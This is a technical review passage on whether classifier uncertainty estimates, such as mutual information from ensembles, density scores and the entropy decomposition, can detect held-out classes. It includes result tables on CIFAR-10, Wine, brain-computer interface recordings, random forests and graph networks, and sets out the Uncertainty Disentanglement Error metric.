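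*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the result to ensembles and mutual information. If one feature of an input increases without limit, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on the logits change linearly, and the softmax converges to a fixed output. If the feature has a different, non-zero effect on each class's logit, the probability of one class converges to 1. The same reasoning applies to each ensemble member, with its own regions, so the mutual information also converges to a fixed value.

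That value need not be low. The mutual information is zero if every member puts all its probability on the same class, but it is ln 2 if half of them put it on one class and half on another. Moving the unseen class in the example from (0, 5) to (0, 50) raises its mutual information only from 0.435 to 0.462, and moving it further adds nothing. The proof excludes features that have no effect on some logit. For example, x₂ has no effect on the classifier with weights (2, 0), whose prediction stays uncertain however large x₂ becomes. In Ulmer and Cinà's two-dimensional experiments, this exclusion applied at only about 6% of the points checked for a single network. An ensemble trained to have diverse members mostly avoided the large regions of constant uncertainty found in the other models.

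Pixel values have a fixed range, so photographs of a held-out class such as cats cannot be arbitrarily far from photographs of dogs, and we can't use a theorem about infinite distance to predict the AUROC for cats. The theorem applies more naturally to tables of measurements, such as medical records, where an unfamiliar patient may have extreme values. For images, its main use is to show that a network's uncertainty does not necessarily grow as inputs become less like the training data.

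To address the far-away case, Hein and colleagues add a training procedure that enforces low confidence away from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class that dominates the original ones as an input moves away from the data, and proves that confidence in the original classes then cannot become arbitrarily high. Neither guarantee would help with an unseen class that lies between known ones, such as one at (0, 0).

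### Feature collapse

The classifiers in the example receive x₂ directly. A deep network instead classifies internal features computed from its input, and those features may omit x₂ because it doesn't help distinguish the known classes. If all the members keep only x₁, they make the same predictions at (0, 5) as at (0, 0), and the mutual information falls from 0.435 to zero.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows this happening in a network trained to separate two clusters of points in a plane. The network squeezed the plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. This overlap between the features of unfamiliar and familiar inputs is called feature collapse. The overlap between dogs and cats that Li and colleagues found is another example.

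Collapse harms an ensemble most when its members share it. If one network maps the tenth animal onto the features of a horse and another onto those of a deer, they disagree and the test succeeds. But the members have the same architecture and training data, so they may well discard the same information. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) raises this objection to ensembles in general, arguing that nothing prevents all the members from being confident about the same foreign input.

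The same paper says that collapse makes detection impossible in principle, which is true if the features overlap completely. To measure the overlap in practice, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of known and foreign images, using labels for both. Even with these labels, it made errors on the harder foreign sets. Its performance estimates the best that a score based on those features could do, though a non-linear classifier might pick up differences that it missed.

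### Zero mutual information at maximal ambiguity

At (0, 0), the measure is part of the problem, along with the classifiers. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) list properties that any measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and show that mutual information lacks some of them. One is that the measure should be highest for complete ignorance. With two classes, a learner who finds every probability of the first class from 0 to 1 equally plausible has a mutual information of about 0.19. A learner who is sure that the probability is exactly 0 or 1, but does not know which, has the maximum of 0.693. Wimmer and colleagues argue that the second learner knows more, and conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

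They also argue that the measure should depend on how widely the plausible probabilities are spread and not on where they lie. Mutual information fails this requirement too, because its value is about a tenth higher for probabilities spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85 than for those spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. This small difference comes from the denominator in Jain and Bates's approximation. The failure under complete ignorance matters more in a test meant to detect ignorance.

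Their most general objection is to adding the two uncertainties together. Before a learner has seen any data, both its total and its epistemic uncertainty ought to be at their maximum. If the two have the same maximum, subtracting one from the other leaves an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even when the labels are in fact random. The same sum also works in the other direction. Total uncertainty cannot exceed ln K, where K is the number of known classes, so

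mutual information ≤ ln K − aleatoric uncertainty.

An input with maximal aleatoric uncertainty must therefore have zero mutual information. With nine known classes, the maximum entropy is ln 9, or about 2.20. If every member divides its probability evenly among the nine classes for the tenth animal, which many people would consider the ideal response, the epistemic estimate is zero. If the members' average entropy is 2.0, the estimate can be at most 0.20.

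The AUROC depends only on rank, so the bound alone need not lower it. The AUROC can fall, however, when the ensemble members agree on an even split between the known classes. The ensemble may then have higher total uncertainty on the unseen class than on any known class, yet give the unseen class the lowest epistemic score.

Wimmer and colleagues also tested an unseen class. They trained classifiers to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. In a ten-member deep ensemble, both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose. With a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of one trained network and draws members from it, almost the entire increase was epistemic. De Jong and colleagues expect the aleatoric estimate to be arbitrary on a held-out class, but the ensemble's result suggests that it can also rise systematically.

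### Density and distance scores

Density scores do not require adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty into a total. After training an ordinary classifier, Mukhoti and colleagues fit one multivariate Gaussian to each class's features. They treat low density under the resulting mixture as high epistemic uncertainty and use the entropy of the softmax output to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The two numbers come from separate calculations and have no common scale, so both can be high for the same input. The version in Hofman and colleagues' library therefore reports no total.

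In the example, suppose the known classes are centred on (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The points (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 5) are 4, 8 and about 10.8 standard deviations from the nearest centre. A distance score flags all three, but mutual information flags only the last. The advantage was smaller on photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the foreign data, Mukhoti and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.913 for both their density score and the mutual information of a five-network ensemble, which takes about five times as much computation to run.

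The method works only if distances between features reflect real differences between inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues state this assumption as a bi-Lipschitz condition. For any two inputs a and b with features f(a) and f(b),

K_L · d(a, b) ≤ d(f(a), f(b)) ≤ K_U · d(a, b),

where d is a distance and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse by keeping different inputs apart. The upper bound keeps the features smooth, so that a small change in the input cannot move them far. To encourage both, the method uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances.

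Mukhoti and colleagues tested the assumption with handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, as the known data and pictures of clothing as the foreign data. The density score separated digits from clothing when the network had both features. In two older architectures without them, the densities overlapped. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found a larger effect with photographs of house numbers as the foreign data, where one method's AUROC rose from 0.498 to 0.959 with the constraint. But they changed the architecture at the same time, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) tests the components separately and attributes most of the reduction in collapse to the residual connections. Training the network to reconstruct its input as well, which should also preserve information, did not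 prevent collapse.

The condition preserves distances between inputs, but distances between images mean little when computed from pixels, which is why van Amersfoort and colleagues use learned features. Two photographs of one dog in different light may be further apart in pixels than photographs of a dog and a cat on the same sofa. If the unseen class is close to a known one in pixels, the lower bound guarantees only a small separation between their features.

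Even without collapse, a distance score depends on how much weight each feature gets. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of one distance score by more than ten percentage points on average. But they chose the directions using the foreign images, and the best directions for one foreign dataset made the score worse on others. In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) see an advantage in building the epistemic score from scratch instead of from the classifier's features, because the classifier has discarded whatever its task does not need.

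### When the correct label is missing

Researchers disagree about whether the uncertainty an unseen class should cause is epistemic. When a classifier trained on nine animals is shown a tenth, the correct label is not among its options. Neither more photographs of the nine nor a perfect choice of weights would add it.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz do call uncertainty about an unseen class epistemic. They split the probability of a labelled example into p(y | x), the probability of the label given the input, and p(x), the probability of the input. They associate aleatoric uncertainty with the first and epistemic uncertainty with the second. A classifier of cows and camels should have high aleatoric uncertainty for a blurred cow and high epistemic uncertainty for a screwdriver. On this account, epistemic uncertainty depends on how unusual the input is, whether or not the classifier has the right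 label available. The drawback is that unusual inputs, such as a white camel, can be easy to classify even if they are rare in the training data.

A classifier that knows cows but not screwdrivers has no correct label for a screwdriver, so Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz add one label for everything outside the known classes. They have no examples of such images, so they give this label to the 5% of known-class validation images with the highest epistemic scores. The system learns from these labels how to weigh its epistemic score against its class probabilities, but this cannot correct an epistemic score that is lower for screwdrivers than for ordinary cows.

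Li and colleagues see the classifier itself as the problem. A model that can output only "cat" or "dog" is misspecified if some inputs are airplanes, because no setting of its weights gives the right answer for them. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's terms, this is model uncertainty. The spread of an ensemble reflects only approximation uncertainty, so an ensemble could represent it perfectly and still fail to indicate that the right label is missing.

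Malinin and Gales propose a third category, distributional uncertainty, for a mismatch between training and test data. They acknowledge that the Bayesian framework treats it as part of model uncertainty, but prefer to give it a term of its own:

P(y | x, D) = ∫∫ p(y | μ) p(μ | x, θ) p(θ | D) dμ dθ.

Here D is the training data, θ the weights and μ a vector of class probabilities. The first factor represents data (aleatoric) uncertainty, the second distributional uncertainty and the third uncertainty about the weights. In an ordinary classifier, θ and the input x determine μ completely, so the second factor can't represent any uncertainty. Malinin and Gales' Prior Network instead outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over μ. For three classes, parameters of (100, 100, 100) and (1, 1, 1) both give an average prediction of one third for each class. The first set concentrates the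 distribution around that even split, which suits an ambiguous image of a familiar kind, while the second makes every μ equally plausible, which suits an image unlike the training data.

This gives the two situations different representations, but the network has to learn when to use them. Malinin and Gales train it on foreign inputs with (1, 1, 1) as the target. As with any training on foreign inputs, the choice of inputs leaves open whether the response will carry over to classes that were absent. In practice they also use a single setting of the weights, so the third factor drops out.

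The definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more or better data could reduce covers a held-out class only if "better data" can include a label that the classifier did not have. Photographs of the tenth animal would remove the classifier's ignorance if it also gained a tenth output, but not if the list of labels stays fixed, as it does in the usual mathematics. Mukhoti and colleagues point out a similar gap for aleatoric uncertainty, which has a meaning only for inputs that the training distribution can produce, since p(y | x) is undefined where p(x) is zero. On a held-out class, there may be no true value against which to check the aleatoric estimate.

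### More data on the known classes

Li and colleagues argue this with a thought experiment. If the classifier had unlimited data on its known classes, its weights would become certain and its epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but the tenth animal would be as unfamiliar as before. If low epistemic uncertainty meant that an input was familiar, every input would then count as familiar. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty about the label is distinct from whether an input comes from a new class.

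This can happen in the logistic example if x₂ now varies slightly among the training examples without affecting the label. The data then constrain w₂, and its standard error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. A hundred times as many examples would reduce a spread of 1 in w₂ to 0.1. The mutual information at (0, 5) would then fall from 0.435 to 0.020, even though there would still be no training examples near that point.

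But if x₂ is exactly 0 in all the data, no amount of data constrains w₂, and the disagreement persists. Whether uncertainty vanishes therefore depends on the model. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared two approximations to a Gaussian process on a regression problem whose training data had a gap in the middle. One used a fixed number of random features. Its uncertainty in the gap was high with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was indistinguishable from its uncertainty where there were data. The other approximation kept the Gaussian process's unlimited flexibility, and its uncertainty in the gap was similar for both training set sizes.

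Li and colleagues' demonstration uses a model of the first sort. They kept the features of a trained network fixed and applied a Laplace approximation to a final linear layer that separated airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the distribution over weights narrowed, and detection worsened until it was little better than a single network's. A full deep network has many more weights that the known classes can leave undetermined, so disagreement among its plausible weight settings may persist with larger training sets.

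Their plots also show the highest class probability in the averaged prediction, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, not mutual information alone. If mutual information falls by the same factor on known and unseen classes, their order and the AUROC stay the same. The AUROC falls when extra data remove disagreement about the unseen class faster than disagreement about the known ones, which could happen if the unseen tenth animal shares most of its features with the other nine.

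## Experiments that hold out each class in turn

De Jong and colleagues held out each class in turn in four datasets. They used four methods to get several predictions from a classifier and two methods to turn those predictions into estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They expected the epistemic estimate to have a high AUROC and the aleatoric estimate to have one near 0.5.

The networks are small and conventional because the experiments were meant to study general behaviour rather than reach high accuracy. For CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, each network has three convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in an image, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. The Wine dataset has 13 measurements per wine and three classes, so a classifier with one class held out is trained on only two. The fourth dataset comes from research on brain–computer interfaces (BCI). It contains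 recordings from nine people, each wearing 22 scalp electrodes, as they imagined one of four movements. Each person has a separate network.

Each cell of the table gives the aleatoric AUROC first and the epistemic AUROC second, averaged over the held-out classes.

| Data | MC dropout | MC-DropConnect | Flipout | Deep ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Entropy decomposition** | | | | |
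| CIFAR-10 | 0.651 / 0.649 | 0.657 / 0.658 | 0.625 / 0.579 | 0.689 / 0.701 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.761 / 0.764 | 0.766 / 0.746 | 0.661 / 0.579 | 0.780 / 0.787 |
| Wine | 0.943 / 0.670 | 0.954 / 0.883 | 0.982 / 0.974 | 0.981 / 0.952 |
| BCI | 0.512 / 0.511 | 0.517 / 0.510 | 0.510 / 0.505 | 0.523 / 0.522 |
| Average | 0.717 / 0.649 | 0.724 / 0.699 | 0.695 / 0.659 | 0.743 / 0.741 |
| **Gaussian logits** | | | | |
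| CIFAR-10 | 0.644 / 0.642 | 0.650 / 0.657 | 0.626 / 0.629 | 0.679 / 0.709 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.753 / 0.769 | 0.748 / 0.780 | 0.649 / 0.673 | 0.768 / 0.811 |
| Wine | 0.971 / 0.961 | 0.959 / 0.957 | 0.981 / 0.981 | 0.985 / 0.984 |
| BCI | 0.517 / 0.512 | 0.510 / 0.509 | 0.512 / 0.514 | 0.514 / 0.516 |
| Average | 0.721 / 0.721 | 0.717 / 0.726 | 0.692 / 0.699 | 0.737 / 0.755 |

The prediction that aleatoric AUROC would be near 0.5 failed on three of the four datasets. It was at least 0.625 for every method on CIFAR-10 and at least 0.943 on Wine. Only the brain recordings gave aleatoric values near 0.5, but the epistemic values were just as low, so neither estimate detected the held-out movement. The networks' aleatoric uncertainty was already high on the ordinary brain recordings, so it could not rise much for an unseen movement.

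De Jong and colleagues conclude that, with the entropy decomposition, the epistemic estimates do worse than the aleatoric ones. That holds in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but not for deep ensembles on the two image sets, where the epistemic estimate's AUROC is higher by 0.012 and 0.007. The CIFAR-10 difference is small but probably not due to the random seeds, since the standard error for that dataset averages 0.002. With Gaussian logits, the epistemic estimate does better in seven of the eight comparisons on images, by as much as 0.043. Even with that gap, the aleatoric AUROC of 0.768 is much closer to the epistemic 0.811 than to the predicted 0.5.

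The averages over the four datasets also depend heavily on Wine. With the entropy decomposition, MC dropout has an average AUROC of 0.717 for the aleatoric estimate and 0.649 for the epistemic one, but without Wine both averages are 0.641. Wine has only 178 samples, 20% of which are used for testing, so each AUROC compares roughly a dozen wines from the held-out class with two dozen from the known classes.

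High aleatoric uncertainty limits mutual information, which may explain the 0.670 on Wine. With two known classes, total uncertainty cannot exceed 0.693. If the average entropy for an unseen wine is 0.65, its mutual information can be at most 0.043, and a known wine could easily score higher if the dropout passes disagree about it slightly. Checking this would require the scores of individual wines.

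### Why both estimates rise

De Jong and colleagues suspect that feature collapse is the cause. They think the problem is unlikely to be specific to one method of separating the uncertainties, because the aleatoric estimate detects the missing class with both methods.

Collapse can explain why detection is weak, but not by itself why the aleatoric estimate detects anything. If the features of held-out cats had the same distribution as those of the known animals and vehicles, both AUROCs would be 0.5. An aleatoric AUROC of 0.689 means that the individual networks' predictions are usually less confident for an unseen image than for a known one. If there is collapse, many of the unseen images must therefore have features similar to those of the harder known images, not the typical ones.

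Held-out images may fall between known classes. Suppose one ensemble member gives an image of a cat a probability of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for frog, and another member reverses the two. The aleatoric estimate is then 0.673 and the epistemic estimate only 0.020. The entropy formula counts nearly all the uncertainty as aleatoric, whether it comes from unreliable labels in the training data or from an unfamiliar animal that looks a little like two familiar ones. If this explanation is right, it was a mistake to expect an AUROC of 0.5 for the aleatoric estimate. Averages this far above 0.5 on three datasets suggest that the estimate rises systematically when a class is missing, since arbitrary responses would put some AUROCs above 0.5 and others below it.

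Weak epistemic estimates could also contribute. In MC dropout, MC-DropConnect and Flipout, the randomness affects only the fully connected layers, so every prediction for an image starts from the same convolutional features. Each member of a deep ensemble learns its own features, so the members can disagree more. On CIFAR-10, the entropy decomposition's epistemic AUROC is 0.649 with MC dropout and 0.701 with an ensemble. But the aleatoric AUROC also rises, from 0.651 to 0.689, so most of the improvement is not specific to the epistemic estimate.

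The Gaussian logits method calculates both uncertainties by sampling logits around the same mean and changing only the variance. If two classes have equal mean logits, both scores equal ln 2 whatever the variances. An unseen image that falls between the known classes will therefore score high on both. This problem is specific to Gaussian logits, so the two methods could mix up the uncertainties for different reasons, which weakens the argument that a shared cause must lie in the features.

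An experimenter could separate these explanations by training a classifier on each network's last hidden layer with the true labels, as Li and colleagues did. If that classifier also did poorly on new images, the network would have discarded the information, and collapse would be the main problem. If it did well, the features would still contain a difference that the uncertainty estimates did not reflect.

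In that case, the experimenter could add members with different architectures to the ensemble. If the epistemic AUROC then rose well above the aleatoric one, the original members were too similar. If networks of very different designs still agreed on an even split between dog and frog, the image probably does lie between the known classes, and more members would not help. The experimenter could also compare the held-out images only with known images of about the same aleatoric uncertainty. An epistemic AUROC above 0.5 in that comparison would show that the epistemic estimate provides information the aleatoric one doesn't.

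### Why the combined score leaves it out

In the first version of their paper, from 2024, de Jong and colleagues presented the held-out class as one of three main experiments and recommended the three together as a standard test. The February 2026 version moves the held-out class to an appendix and combines the other two experiments, with label noise and smaller training sets, into a single measure called the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error. They say they excluded the held-out class because both uncertainty estimates behave so similarly on it, but they still consider the experiment potentially useful in a broader evaluation.

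That is an awkward reason, because similar behaviour is the failure that the measure is supposed to detect. A method could improve its combined score without getting better at recognising an unseen class as a gap in its knowledge. A better reason to leave the experiment out is that experimenters have no reference for the aleatoric uncertainty of a missing class. When they shuffle more labels or remove more data, they know which way the true uncertainty should move, and they can use the loss of accuracy as a reference. De Jong and colleagues also define epistemic uncertainty as the difference between the model and a true function that covers unfamiliar inputs too, and for a missing class that function gives a label the model cannot output.

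Some applications do not need to distinguish the two uncertainties. De Jong and colleagues point out that a medical system that refers every uncertain case to a doctor can use a score that rises with either one.

### Random forests on four kinds of data

The results above come from neural networks, mostly small image classifiers. In *Towards Knowledge Uncertainty Estimation for Open Set Recognition*, Pires, Barandas and colleagues (2020) instead used random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, each trained on its own random resample of the data. Their forests had 50 trees, and the entropy decomposition works the same way for a forest's predictions.

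They tested 29 choices of missing classes. For handwritten digits, they held out each of the ten in turn. For smartphone recordings of six activities, they made nine choices by holding out each activity and three groups of activities, such as going up and down stairs. For measurements of how 30 kinds of microbe scatter laser light, they grouped the microbes by the drug that treats them and held out eight groups. For recordings of fetal heart rate and contractions, they trained only on classes that doctors considered normal and treated suspicious and pathological records as unseen.

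They computed AUROCs for total uncertainty and for mutual information, but not for the aleatoric estimate alone. They assessed that estimate by rejecting the most uncertain inputs and checking whether accuracy improved on the rest. They also proposed a density score, which measures how common each of an input's features is in the class the forest assigns it to. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Data | Choices of missing classes | Total | Mutual information | Density score |
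| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microbes | 8 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Activities | 9 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Digits | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Fetal heart rate | 2 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| All | 29 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Mutual information, the epistemic estimate, did better than total uncertainty on 17 of the 29 choices of missing group, worse on ten and equally well on two. The difference varied greatly between groups. When two *Candida* yeasts were missing, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.87 and total uncertainty 0.31. When *Salmonella* was missing, mutual information had 0.71 and total uncertainty 0.91.

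The other two scores for the yeasts limit what the missing aleatoric score could have been. Total uncertainty was lower for the yeast in 69% of the pairs of yeast and known samples, and mutual information was higher in 87%, so both must hold in at least 56% of pairs. In those pairs, the aleatoric estimate (total uncertainty minus mutual information) must be lower for the yeast. Ties aside, the estimate's AUROC therefore cannot have been above about 0.44. This means average entropy can fall on an unseen class, even though it rose on average in the experiments of de Jong and colleagues.

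The fetal heart records are the most worrying case. The forest was usually less uncertain about pathological records than about normal ones, with an AUROC of 0.31 for total uncertainty, and mutual information was no better than chance at 0.51. On the same records, the density score reached 0.83, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data, reached 0.98. The measurements therefore separated the pathological records from the normal ones, so feature collapse in a neural network cannot be the cause. The trees had learned to tell normal classes apart, and for records outside the range of those classes, their predictions were mostly confident and differed too little from tree to tree.

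Neither of the other detectors worked well for every held-out class. The same support vector machine had an AUROC of only 0.35 on *Salmonella* and 0.21 on walking. The density score never fell below 0.5, but it was only 0.54 when standing was held out, compared with 0.82 for mutual information.

### Graphs with missing classes

Researchers have also tested missing classes on graphs, where the items to classify are connected. In a citation graph, for example, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation and each class is a field of research. A graph neural network classifies a paper by combining the paper's features with those of its neighbours, in a step called propagation.

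*Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler et al., 2021) holds out a class by removing its nodes from the training set but keeping them in the graph. In a citation graph, the network never gets labels for papers in the held-out field, but it can still use their features when it processes papers that cite them. The network is therefore more exposed to the held-out class than in an image experiment, where all images of the class, such as cats, are supposed to be removed from training.

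The edges also help at test time, because nodes from a missing class tend to be connected to one another. A cluster of odd papers that cite one another is stronger evidence of a new field than a single odd paper, which might look like an error. Stadler and colleagues' method detected the missing classes better, by 12 to 16 percentage points, when it used the edges to estimate uncertainty. A high AUROC on a graph may therefore depend on the unseen examples being connected to one another, and may not carry over to a single paper from a new field if all its neighbours belong to known fields.

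In these experiments, the epistemic estimate was better at detecting unfamiliar nodes, and the aleatoric estimate was better at detecting misclassified ones. *Improvements on Uncertainty Quantification for Node Classification via Distance-Based Regularization* (2023) also compared both estimates on held-out classes and found the epistemic one better. To show how much the graph contributes, it included a version without the final propagation layer, so that the output depends only on a node's own features.

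These results are closer to what de Jong and colleagues predicted than their own results were, but they show only that the epistemic estimate is better, not that the aleatoric AUROC is 0.5. The type of estimator may matter as much as the type of data. Stadler and colleagues' method derives epistemic uncertainty from the amount of training evidence near a node rather than from disagreement between networks, so its aleatoric and epistemic estimates do not come from splitting a fixed total. Running a deep ensemble with the entropy decomposition on the same held-out classes would show how much of the difference in results is due to the estimator.

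Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, report OOD AUROCs for aleatoric and epistemic estimates in an inductive setting, where the network normally does not see the test nodes during training. This removes the indirect exposure in Stadler and colleagues' design. Like Stadler and colleagues, Fuchsgruber and colleagues find that the aleatoric estimate is often better for detecting misclassified nodes, and they suggest that this task may be a more suitable benchmark for aleatoric uncertainty.

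Papers often evaluate epistemic and aleatoric estimates on separate tasks. *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses the epistemic estimate only to detect missing classes and the aleatoric estimate only to detect misclassified nodes. It uses five selections of missing classes for each dataset, so its results depend less on any one choice. But this design cannot show whether the aleatoric estimate would have detected the missing classes equally well. In a related result, De Jong and colleagues prove that an estimator that reports total uncertainty as both estimates can satisfy any requirement that each estimate merely rise with its own source of uncertainty.

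*Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth* (2026) avoids this gap by using total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in turn to detect the same missing classes. It also tests an ensemble in which each member receives a resampled version of the graph, so that disagreement between members reflects uncertainty about the graph's connections as well as the model's weights. The resampling does not preserve all the properties of the original graph, as the paper acknowledges, but this does not necessarily make detection worse. The paper uses the same missing classes as Stadler and colleagues for every ensemble member. This makes results comparable between papers, but does not show how the results would change if other classes were missing.

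### How much depends on the missing class

De Jong and colleagues report averages over the held-out classes, so their table does not show whether some classes are much harder to detect than others. Liznerski and colleagues publish results for each class, but for anomaly detectors, which do not estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Their results are evidence about how much the held-out classes differ, but not about whether a classifier can separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

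The table shows three of the seven detectors on CIFAR-10. Deep SVDD is trained only on the known images. It learns to map them close to a single point, and an image's distance from that point is its anomaly score. The second detector is an ordinary two-class network trained to separate the known images from a large collection of outside photographs. The third uses CLIP without further training. It compares each image with captions that name the nine known classes and with the caption "a photo of something", and the anomaly score is the probability assigned to "a photo of something". All values are AUROCs averaged over two random seeds.

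| Missing class | Deep SVDD | Trained with outside images | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airplane | 0.623 | 0.879 | 0.962 |
| Automobile | 0.527 | 0.903 | 0.960 |
| Bird | 0.542 | 0.860 | 0.935 |
| Cat | 0.396 | 0.841 | 0.905 |
| Deer | 0.566 | 0.770 | 0.795 |
| Dog | 0.499 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| Frog | 0.532 | 0.864 | 0.940 |
| Horse | 0.477 | 0.882 | 0.934 |
| Ship | 0.547 | 0.920 | 0.978 |
| Truck | 0.511 | 0.892 | 0.900 |
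| Mean | 0.522 | 0.866 | 0.922 |

For the network trained with outside images, the AUROC ranges from 0.770 for deer to 0.920 for ships. The standard deviation between the two seeds is at most about 0.005 for any class, which is far too small to explain this range. The choice of class also matters more than the choice between similar detectors. The four detectors that Liznerski and colleagues trained from scratch with outside images have mean AUROCs between 0.842 and 0.866. If one research group tested the best of the four on deer and another tested the worst on ships, the worst would appear better by 0.127.

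Deer are the hardest held-out class to detect and ships the easiest for all six detectors that use outside images or CLIP. This suggests that the difficulty depends largely on the images and the remaining classes rather than on any one detector. Deep SVDD does not follow this pattern, but its results are close to chance and vary much more between seeds, with a standard deviation of almost 0.12 for frogs.

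The same kind of two-class network recognised deer well in Liznerski and colleagues' one-versus-rest test, with an AUROC of 0.971 when deer were the normal class. There, the network could learn what distinguishes deer from other things. In the leave-one-class-out test, it learns what nine other classes have in common that separates them from outside photographs, and a deer may look more like a member of that mixed group than like an outsider.

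The spread is similar with 30 classes from ImageNet, where the images are larger and the classes more specific. The network trained with outside images has a mean AUROC of 0.882, but its results range from 0.813 for parking meters to 0.950 for strawberries. The hardest class varies more between detectors. CLIP does worst on hourglasses, at 0.873, and reaches 0.924 on parking meters. A class that is hard for one detector is therefore not always a difficult test for another.

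## Experiments that add label noise or remove training data

The effects of holding out a class are hard to predict, so de Jong and colleagues based their main test on two other changes to the training data. Replacing some training labels at random should raise aleatoric uncertainty, because it makes the label less certain given the image. Removing part of the training set leaves the classifier with less evidence, which should raise epistemic uncertainty.

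### The paired design

Ideally, each manipulation changes only one kind of uncertainty. Randomly swapping labels does not change the number or content of the photographs, so epistemic uncertainty should stay roughly constant. Removing photographs at random leaves the share of ambiguous ones the same, so aleatoric uncertainty should stay constant. A good estimate of either kind should therefore change when that kind of uncertainty changes, which de Jong and colleagues call consistency, and stay constant when only the other kind changes, which they call orthogonality.

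An estimator can be consistent without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. For example, it could add the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties together and report the sum as its estimate of each. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

| Condition | True aleatoric | True epistemic | Reported under both names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known classes, clean labels, all data | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
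| Noisy labels | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Less data | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Held-out class | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The "epistemic" number rises from 0.3 to 0.6 when data are removed, and the "aleatoric" number rises from 0.3 to 0.9 when labels are shuffled, so both are consistent. The estimator also passes a held-out-class test of its epistemic score, because 0.7 is higher than 0.3. Its flaw is that each number also responds to the wrong source. Label noise raises the "epistemic" number to 0.9 and removing data raises the "aleatoric" number to 0.6, although the true value does not change in either case.

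If U_a and U_e are the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties, the covariance of their sum with U_e is Var(U_e) + Cov(U_a, U_e). This is positive whenever U_e varies and the two are not negatively correlated, and the same holds for U_a. Something similar happened with the random forests of Pires and colleagues, where total uncertainty detected missing digits as well as mutual information did.

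### Results on four datasets

De Jong and colleagues trained each classifier on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data, keeping the classes balanced. In a separate series, they used all the data and shuffled the labels of 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%. They used the same datasets and methods as in their held-out-class experiment.

The researchers could not observe the true uncertainties, so they used drops in accuracy as a reference. They treated the drop from removing training data as added epistemic uncertainty and the drop from shuffling labels as added aleatoric uncertainty. The table gives the correlation between these drops and each average uncertainty estimate on CIFAR-10.

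| Method | Less data: epistemic (ideal 1) | Less data: aleatoric (ideal 0) | Label noise: aleatoric (ideal 1) | Label noise: epistemic (ideal 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Entropy decomposition** | | | | |
| MC dropout | 0.994 | −0.876 | 0.933 | 0.266 |
| MC-DropConnect | 0.917 | −0.728 | 0.981 | 0.486 |
| Flipout | 0.899 | 0.130 | 0.585 | 0.484 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.958 | −0.902 | 0.927 | 0.312 |
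| **Gaussian logits** | | | | |
| MC dropout | 0.130 | −0.852 | 0.962 | 0.975 |
| MC-DropConnect | 0.778 | −0.695 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Flipout | 0.848 | 0.453 | 0.751 | 0.725 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.106 | −0.900 | 0.974 | 0.996 |

With the entropy decomposition, the epistemic estimate closely follows the amount of training data and responds less to label noise. With Gaussian logits, it follows label noise almost perfectly, and for dropout and ensembles it hardly follows the amount of data. For most methods, the aleatoric estimate falls when training data are removed, although it should stay the same.

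The entropy decomposition looks somewhat better on CIFAR-10 than on the brain recordings, where its epistemic estimate had a correlation of at least 0.915 with label noise for all four methods.

### The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error

De Jong and colleagues combine the four correlations into one score. With u_a and u_e for the estimates and ρ for correlation,

UDE = ( |ρ(u_a, U_a) − 1| + |ρ(u_e, U_e) − 1| + |ρ(u_a, U_e)| + |ρ(u_e, U_a)| ) / 4.

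A perfect pair of estimates scores 0. An estimator that gives a perfect measure of total uncertainty for both estimates has all four correlations equal to 1 and scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. A pair with all four correlations equal to 0 also scores 0.5. A perfect pair with the names swapped scores 1, and negative correlations in the first two terms can raise the score above 1.

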